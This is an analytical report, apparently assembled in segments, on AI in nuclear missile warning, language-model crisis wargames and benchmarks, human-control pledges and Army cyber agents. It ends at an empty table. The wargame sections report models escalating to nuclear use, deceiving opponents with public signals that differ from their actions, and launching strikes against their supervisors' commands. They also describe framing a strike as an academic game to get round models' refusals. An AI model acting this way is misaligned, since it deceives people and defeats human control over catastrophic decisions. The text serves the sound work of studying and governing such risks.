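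The main objection to using AI for missile warning is that the training data lacks the events that matter most. No one has recorded a large nuclear attack, and the causes of past false alarms were mostly new at the time. The moon over Greenland and the sunlight on the clouds surprised the engineers who had designed the sensors, and a model trained on earlier recordings would have had no example of either. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or make a real attack resemble something the software has learned to ignore.

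AI could also hide uncertainty when it combines satellite and radar data into one alert. A confidence score of 80 per cent could mean that both detected something fairly convincing, or that the satellites detected a clear launch while a working radar detected nothing. In the second case officers should suspect a false alarm, as they did in 1979, but the score would be the same. In a 1980 memo quoted by Time, Brown assured Carter that nobody would take "irretrievable actions" because of "ambiguous computer information". That safeguard works only if decision-makers can see that the information is ambiguous.

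To keep much of the benefit and avoid part of this danger, different teams could train separate models on different data, with each model interpreting one kind of sensor. Officers would see each model's results, including any disagreement, and could still open the original readings. Hays's recommendations of redundancy and independent audits are consistent with this design. But officers would have more to look at, which is the problem AI was supposed to solve. New sensors make this harder, because most of the small satellites lack the strict certification for nuclear use that SBIRS has. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from these satellites, and nobody has published an answer.

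The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises concerns about a different use of AI, in attempts to predict a missile launch and disable the missile beforehand. The early signs that Correll hopes to find could give diplomats days instead of minutes. But before a launch, satellites have no exhaust to detect and radars have no missile to track. A model might infer an attack from lorries that are only leaving a base for an exercise, and a strike on the other side's launchers would then start the war that the warning was meant to prevent.

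Testing a language model for any of these roles is difficult because the obvious test cases are famous false alarms. Accounts of Petrov's decision are widely available online and therefore in the training data, so a model that dismisses a warning of five missiles as a false alarm may only be repeating those accounts. Testers would have to invent faults that nobody has written about and include some scenarios in which a small attack is real.

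## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how language models make decisions in a crisis by having them lead countries in invented crises and recommend actions to governments. In the best-known study, from February 2026, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. In a larger test later that year, models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers. Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap, and the design also affects how far the results apply to a real headquarters.

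### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models escalated to more serious forms of conflict and none became more peaceful over the course of a game. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that violent actions were still less common than peaceful ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on people's ratings, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief.

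Unlike that experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had human players. The researchers recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams in the same crisis.

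The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the AI weapon for automatic targeting. The models also simulated individual leaders poorly. Their simulated discussions contained little disagreement, and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the actions chosen.

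Elbaum and Panter then tested whether users could reduce escalation themselves. They repeated part of the eight-country game with a small model from the French company Mistral, which they expected to escalate easily. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling the model to write down ways to reduce tension before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

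Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is reassuring for a staff that writes its instructions carefully, but it also means that leaving out one sentence can greatly change the advice. The score didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including some that reason at length before answering, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions. Fujimoto and Benz report that in some simulations, models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands.

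### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how models behave against an opponent that remembers, predicts and deceives. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

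In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose its action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, then saw each other's signal and action.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne had assigned each option a value from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

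Payne also added accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. Once a model chose any nuclear option, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace its choice with an option one to three steps more severe. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent was not.

The results distinguish tactical nuclear weapons, which the models used against military targets, from strategic attacks on cities.

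| Model | Games at tactical use or above | Games at strategic threats or above | Games with strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Either side | 95% | 76% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war occurred in three of the 21 games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it to strategic nuclear war. There were 46 accidents across all the games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe. Payne reports clearly that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, but elsewhere he writes that the model "proved willing" to go that far,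 which his data do not support.

The 95 per cent figure covers every game in which a side reached tactical nuclear use or any higher step, but two of the higher steps are threats. On three occasions a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual use may be slightly lower. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, instead gives 95 per cent as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

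Nuclear use can occur in a high share of games even if models choose it in a low share of decisions. According to the critique of Payne's data on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or above in at most 11 per cent of its moves. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The models therefore stayed below nuclear use on most turns, but in a real crisis a single use would be a catastrophe.

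No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of decisions. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that his rules made any concession lose ground to a more forceful action, and several briefings warned that backing down would bring disaster.

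The models also used their signals to deceive. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, which built trust, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After any nuclear action, including a threat, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

### What a deadline changed

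Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. Half of them ended well before that, because one side had already gained a decisive lead. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins were:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
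| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Most of this reversal came from GPT-5.2. On Payne's scale, its average action rose from 78, just below a full conventional assault, to 200, between deploying nuclear weapons and exploding one as a demonstration. The averages for Claude and Gemini hardly moved, and Claude lost more often because GPT-5.2 played differently. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

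In one game the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional forces, as it had previously, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack just afterwards. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings made GPT-5.2 strongly reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

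The evidence that the deadline itself had an effect is weaker than it appears from the table. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 chose restraint, but he doesn't say how many there were. There were also very few games.

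The game's deadline also differs from one in a war because nobody could retaliate after the last turn, so a losing side had little reason to hold back. A real enemy could still retaliate with its surviving missiles. The deadline's effect might shrink if play continued afterward and losses still counted.

Even with these doubts, the deadline result matters more for live use than the overall rate of nuclear use. Military users can use exercises to identify and reject a model that is always aggressive, but they could easily approve one that is cautious until time runs short. This is because most tests and staff exercises lack the pressure of a real attack, when a president may have only minutes to decide. Gemini made a similar mistake when it relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

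If a deadline makes a model's advice more extreme, it does so when officers have the least time to check that advice. Staff messages often include deadlines, and an officer might type one into a prompt without thinking of it as an instruction to take risks. Payne's study doesn't establish whether a single sentence mentioning a deadline would be enough to make the advice more extreme.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

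*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) compares models using a fixed set of questions instead of a game, which allows many more measurements. Its 151 scenarios put different countries in the role of the government receiving advice. With sentences added to some versions to raise the stakes, this produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses. The team came from CSIS and from Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the team has released the data for others to check.

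Half of the scenarios are about escalation. In these, a model recommends no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The others concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another country's nuclear programme.

The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. But Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, so its average behaviour does little to predict its rare recommendations of nuclear use.

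The number of decisions in each game could explain part of the difference between these low rates and the results of Payne's games. If each of 31 decisions had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the difference may come from opponents who fight back and rules that reward force. Both studies used GPT-5.2, but they used different versions of Claude and Gemini.

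Another problem was that the models sometimes gave different answers when a question was repeated. The table gives the share of escalation prompts on which each model's five answers agreed, and the share on which they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
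| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Two officers who ask the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice, and an officer who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. Asking several times would show that the answers vary, but it would also let an officer stop at the answer he preferred.

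Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

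The country receiving advice mattered more. Across all models, nuclear recommendations made up 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This may reflect differences in countries' nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice. Models advising China, for example, sometimes cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Elbaum and Panter report that an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which covered foreign policy more broadly, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A model's behaviour in one kind of crisis therefore appears to be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

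Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). The paper describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins by launching them. All the prompts in Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark were in English.

The fixed options left out some sensible answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate on arms control in about 70 per cent of their original answers, but in some cases they may have declined only because the sole alternative was unconditional cooperation.

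AI companies have released stronger models since both studies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports tests of some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Language about coercion made all eight models tested more escalatory, while language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Framing still affected the stronger models, but these results are weak evidence of how they would handle nuclear weapons.

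### From a game to a headquarters

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he argues that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he adds that he expects AI to influence combat decisions at lower levels soon.

This is a good reason to study the models, but it doesn't show that a model that plays aggressively would also give aggressive advice. Payne's models had to choose one action every turn and try to win. An adviser can present several options with their risks, ask for more information or recommend waiting, and the commander can refuse the advice. The benchmark's task is closer to advising because its models recommended actions to a government, but they also had to pick from a list. The benchmark paper treats a single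 bad recommendation as a smaller concern than planning tools that offer nuclear threats so often that the threats begin to seem normal.

Payne's prompts also encouraged escalation. The briefing for the first-strike game included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another briefing players were told that, with their regime at stake, they must consider all options. In response to a related criticism, that his Cold War setting may have primed the models, Payne argues that each model played both sides and that identical briefings produced very different behaviour. This shows that the models differ, but the briefings could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

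The benchmark's added sentences moved GPT-5.2 by about four percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much wording alone might contribute, although Payne's briefings were longer and more insistent. The game's scoring may have mattered more. Players gained territory by using force, and the rules counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A model that launched alone could win, so escalating was often a good strategy. Outside a game, a planning tool could favor escalation for the same reason if it scored options by territory gained and ignored deaths.

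Presenting the question as a game can also get around a model's refusals. In the Japanese-language study, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike when asked directly. Military software could accidentally have the same effect if it rephrased the question as a request to rank options by number.

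Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that wargames played by language models provide evidence about the models, not about how human leaders would behave. Military wargames exist to study people's judgement, which a model cannot supply. Payne also warns that simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning, though he is more hopeful about using them to explore strategy. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI simulations can map possible routes to war without predicting which one leaders would take.

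Panda and Reddie find the escalation itself unsurprising, given the texts the models were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. If Panda and Reddie are right, the objection that the models were playing a game rather than advising is weaker, because a model advising a headquarters would have the same bias from its training texts.

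People also escalate in games. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game involving senior officials, ended in a simulated all-out nuclear war. But Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research which found that nuclear use increased when the US military replaced human players with computer models, long before language models existed. It is still unknown whether today's language models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne's study had no human players. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so sharply that it would have required a very large group. The Taiwan game included 214 experts, but they had no nuclear weapons to use.

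## Agreements that a human will decide on nuclear use

The United States, Britain, France and China have declared that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The declarations are short, and none is a treaty. They differ in how much of the decision they cover, which matters because AI is likely to influence a nuclear decision well before a leader gives an order.

### What governments promised between 2022 and 2025

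In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the work that precedes an order, but the three governments did not define which actions are critical.

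In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make a similar promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

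Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither the United States nor China had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. He called human control over the decision "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 statement because it leaves out "informing and executing". RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications.

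US domestic rules have changed since then. In October 2024 the Biden administration barred federal agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, in rules tied to a national security memorandum that the Trump administration later revoked. In the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A law is harder to undo than a memorandum, but this provision includes no inspections or penalties.

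The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, which demanded "human control and oversight" over entire nuclear command systems. It warned that AI could shorten response times and produce hallucinations, and urged nuclear states to publish policies on keeping humans in control. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and every other nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS (2026). France and Britain therefore did not support it, even though it quoted their own promise approvingly. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

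The Assembly also adopted a milder resolution on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations reported that Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against it. The American delegation objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

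### The US–China talks of 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Their governments had held none for two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed on an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements. The White House announced them too, but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, though China's English list still uses "AI".

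According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. When the false report about the Chinese ship led to a planned boarding, American officials had no reason to treat the operation as an AI incident until shortly before the boarding was due. China's list also included an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. This might have been more useful, because officers could use an ordinary crisis line without knowing whether software had caused the problem.

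Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's first wording could cover a model's choice of a single target, but his second covers only launching a major operation. The American strikes on Iran would satisfy the second and perhaps the first, since officials say that humans made the final decisions.

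China's account is less specific and does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. That agreement is therefore less well documented than the Lima statement, which the White House published and the General Assembly later cited as a joint affirmation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

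| Text | Who supports it | What humans control | Information given to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision | Covered, if "critical" |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| US defence law, fiscal 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision | Not mentioned explicitly |
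| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them a nuclear weapons state | The whole command system | Covered |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | "Any military decisions", or only "major" operations | Unclear |

### A free decision on filtered information

A leader can fully control a decision and still depend on a model for nearly everything he knows about it. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a conventional war. Overnight, one side's intelligence services receive 600 reports about the enemy's missile forces. The president has ten minutes and a one-page briefing that a language model has prepared.

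| Step | What the model does | What the president doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks the 20 reports that best match the request "signs of an attack" | Several reports that the enemy's missile launchers are driving to a training ground |
| Summary | Condenses the 20 reports into a paragraph | An analyst's phrase "may be preparing to launch", which has become "is preparing to launch" |
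| Ranking | Scores five responses by how many launchers each would destroy, and lists the top three | The options of waiting and of telephoning the enemy's leader, which would destroy none |

The president questions his advisers, who have read the same page. He rejects the first option, a large nuclear strike, and chooses the second, a small one against the missile base. Officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out. The president could have refused at any point, so the sequence complies with the Lima statement. It also satisfies the American law's requirement for human action in carrying out the order.

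The missing reports can make a large difference even if the president reasons perfectly. The standard rule for updating a belief is:

odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

Suppose the person deciding on nuclear use starts with a 10 per cent chance that an attack is coming, or odds of 1 to 9. Reports of launchers on the move are six times as likely before an attack as at other times, so they raise the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance. Reports that the launchers are heading for a training ground are ten times as likely if no attack is coming, so they would lower the odds to 0.6 to 9, or about 6 per cent. In this illustrative case, leaving out the few reports about the training ground makes an attack seem more than six times as likely.

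The 2022 statement might cover this case, since choosing the reports was critical to informing the president. But a government could argue that it kept its promise because an officer read and approved the page, even if the officer never saw the original 600 reports.

Human staffs also leave things out and present doubtful claims as certain. A model might do better, because it can read all 600 reports and could find the ones about the training ground if someone asked for evidence against an attack. The danger in the example comes from using one model for every step and giving the same page to everyone who might challenge it. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires understanding the political and military context, which AI may not be able to do.

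### Proposals for the earlier steps

Several researchers want governments to address more than the final decision on nuclear use. Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, propose that states work out how much human control they require and set red lines for the extent and type of AI in nuclear and related systems. Within three weeks of the Lima statement, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, called for a broader approach.

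In the example, a limit on extent might allow a model to sort and translate reports but not to withhold any from the president's advisers. A limit on type might allow narrow software that tracks missiles but forbid a language model from estimating the chance of an attack or ranking nuclear options. A government could also promise that duty officers will always have direct access to the sensor data, which officers used to expose the false alarm of 1979.

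States would first have to agree on where a nuclear decision begins. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that it matters how each nuclear-armed state defines the process leading up to a decision on nuclear use. Ideas such as human judgement and the ability to intervene come from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which states interpret them very differently. SIPRI suggests that nuclear-armed states begin by identifying the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. For example, two rivals might both fear software that recommends a strike before any missile is launched, even if they disagree on other points.

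Such talks would involve systems that both sides want. American commanders hope to use AI in missile warning, and Chinese writers discuss AI as a source of information for decisions. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese debates on the benefits and risks of AI, including in nuclear command.

Another approach leaves most of the choices to each country. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers policymakers five principles for bringing AI into their nuclear forces, the first of which is that humans are the most essential element of command. National rules are quicker to write than a treaty, and they could protect a country from failures in its own software even if its rivals adopt none.

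### Verification, secrecy and lost advantage

Governments would give up little by promising that a human will make the final decision on nuclear use, since few leaders would want a machine to make it for them. They therefore have their own reasons to keep the promise, even though nobody can check it. But a country might expect to gain by breaking limits on AI in warning and analysis.

Checking such limits would be very hard. Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can repeat. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. No comparable instrument can show what a model will do in a crisis, and research on the inner workings of neural networks has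 not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Even if inspectors found no language model in a command centre, technicians could install one the next day.

The pace of development adds to the difficulty, since a model could be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating about it. Private companies also build most of the leading models, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Arms control is struggling even for weapons that inspectors can count. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

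Fujimoto and Benz therefore think confidence-building measures are more promising in the near term. These measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, two governments could describe how they test warning software, or tell each other about past false alarms. A state could lie about either, but it could gain from an honest exchange, because a rival's false alarm is dangerous to both countries.

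Secrecy is a stronger objection to inspection than to published rules. An enemy who knew how a model selected reports could flood it with misleading ones, so no state is likely to reveal those details. A state could still publish a rule that advisers must see the evidence that no attack is under way. The General Assembly's resolution allows for this concern by asking for voluntary reports "without prejudice to national security". Even so, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

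A government may also fear losing an advantage. The Trump administration describes AI as a race for global dominance. A complete ban on AI in warning systems would also rule out software that could catch a faulty sensor. These are good arguments against a complete ban but weaker ones against narrow limits. A president gains little from a faster ranking of nuclear options if the ranking leaves out the option to wait. Bessent himself said that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

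### Russia, Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Russia is not known to have made a public pledge like China's in Lima. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president, which implies human control, but the doctrine does not address AI. Russia voted against both UN resolutions in December 2025. Russia and North Korea had cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on military AI a year earlier, when the United States was still in favour.

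Russia also inherited Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which automates part of a decision to retaliate. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, such as Valery Yarynich, and from journalists who interviewed them, so the details are uncertain and may be out of date.

By their accounts, Perimeter stays dormant until the leadership switches it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitor the country's territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shock waves and radiation. If the sensors detect explosions and communication with the General Staff is lost, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders reportedly considered and rejected a version without a crew,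 which is why writers describe the system as semi-automatic.

Perimeter may reduce the risk of launching on a false warning, because a leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful one, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But once the system is on, the crew would be in much the same position as the president with his one-page briefing. They could refuse to launch, but they would have little information beyond the sensor readings and no superior to ask. A broken communication line and a false sensor reading are unlikely to coincide in peacetime, but both become more likely in a large conventional war.

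In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. There is no public evidence that it uses a language model or other modern AI, and it would not need either to detect explosions and dead communication lines.

A law North Korea passed in 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the North's command system. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would launch it under standing orders.

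## AI agents at US Army Cyber Command

Soldiers working on military computer networks make small decisions all day, such as whether to block a connection or disconnect a laptop. US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and hacks into those of its enemies, began giving some of this work to AI agents in 2026. Its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says that people still supervise all of the agents' work and that he plans to loosen the limits on the agents as they learn.

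### From a proposed command to an action

A model that plans an air strike produces only text, and people still have to load the weapons and fly the aircraft. In network defense, some of the model's text can be code or commands that a computer runs directly. If a laptop on an Army base starts sending files to an unknown address, an agent can recommend that an officer disconnect the laptop, or it can write the command that disconnects it. The program around the model determines whether that command waits for the officer's approval, so changing one setting can be enough to let the agent act without it.

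The action takes seconds, and the agent can immediately use the result to choose its next step. Engineers can build practice networks that closely resemble real ones, so agents can rehearse this work thousands of times before they operate on a live system, which no staff can do for an air campaign.

Some of the command's AI tools only provide information, and a soldier still decides how to stop an intruder. Analysts can use NimbusAI and GuardianGPT to ask questions about large pools of network data in ordinary language and get briefings, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

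Army leaders want to go further because attackers are getting faster. By July 2026, researchers had found that AI had helped identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*). Eubank told reporters it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to repair flaws faster, and asked how the Army could stop being "limited by human speed", Breaking Defense reported. In the same article, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said AI already helps detect intrusions on Pentagon networks. He now wants agents that stop a breach themselves instead of only warning people.

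### Task Force Lexington

Eubank's command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train agents, and he revealed it that August. It had eight to ten civilians and service members who worked only on AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Within about 45 days, they had agents that imitated how people in the command worked.

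Each agent has a job that people also do. Some are developers or data engineers. Others are host analysts, who examine individual computers for signs of an intruder, or exploitation analysts, who study how to get into a target's systems. Others form a red team, which plays the attacker against the Army's own defences. In August the command also had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, though neither DefenseScoop nor AFCEA, a military communications association, reports how many agents are in an element. By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams normally consist of people who hunt for intruders in military networks.

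Eubank described the agents' training, which has roughly four stages, in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* and in later speeches.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
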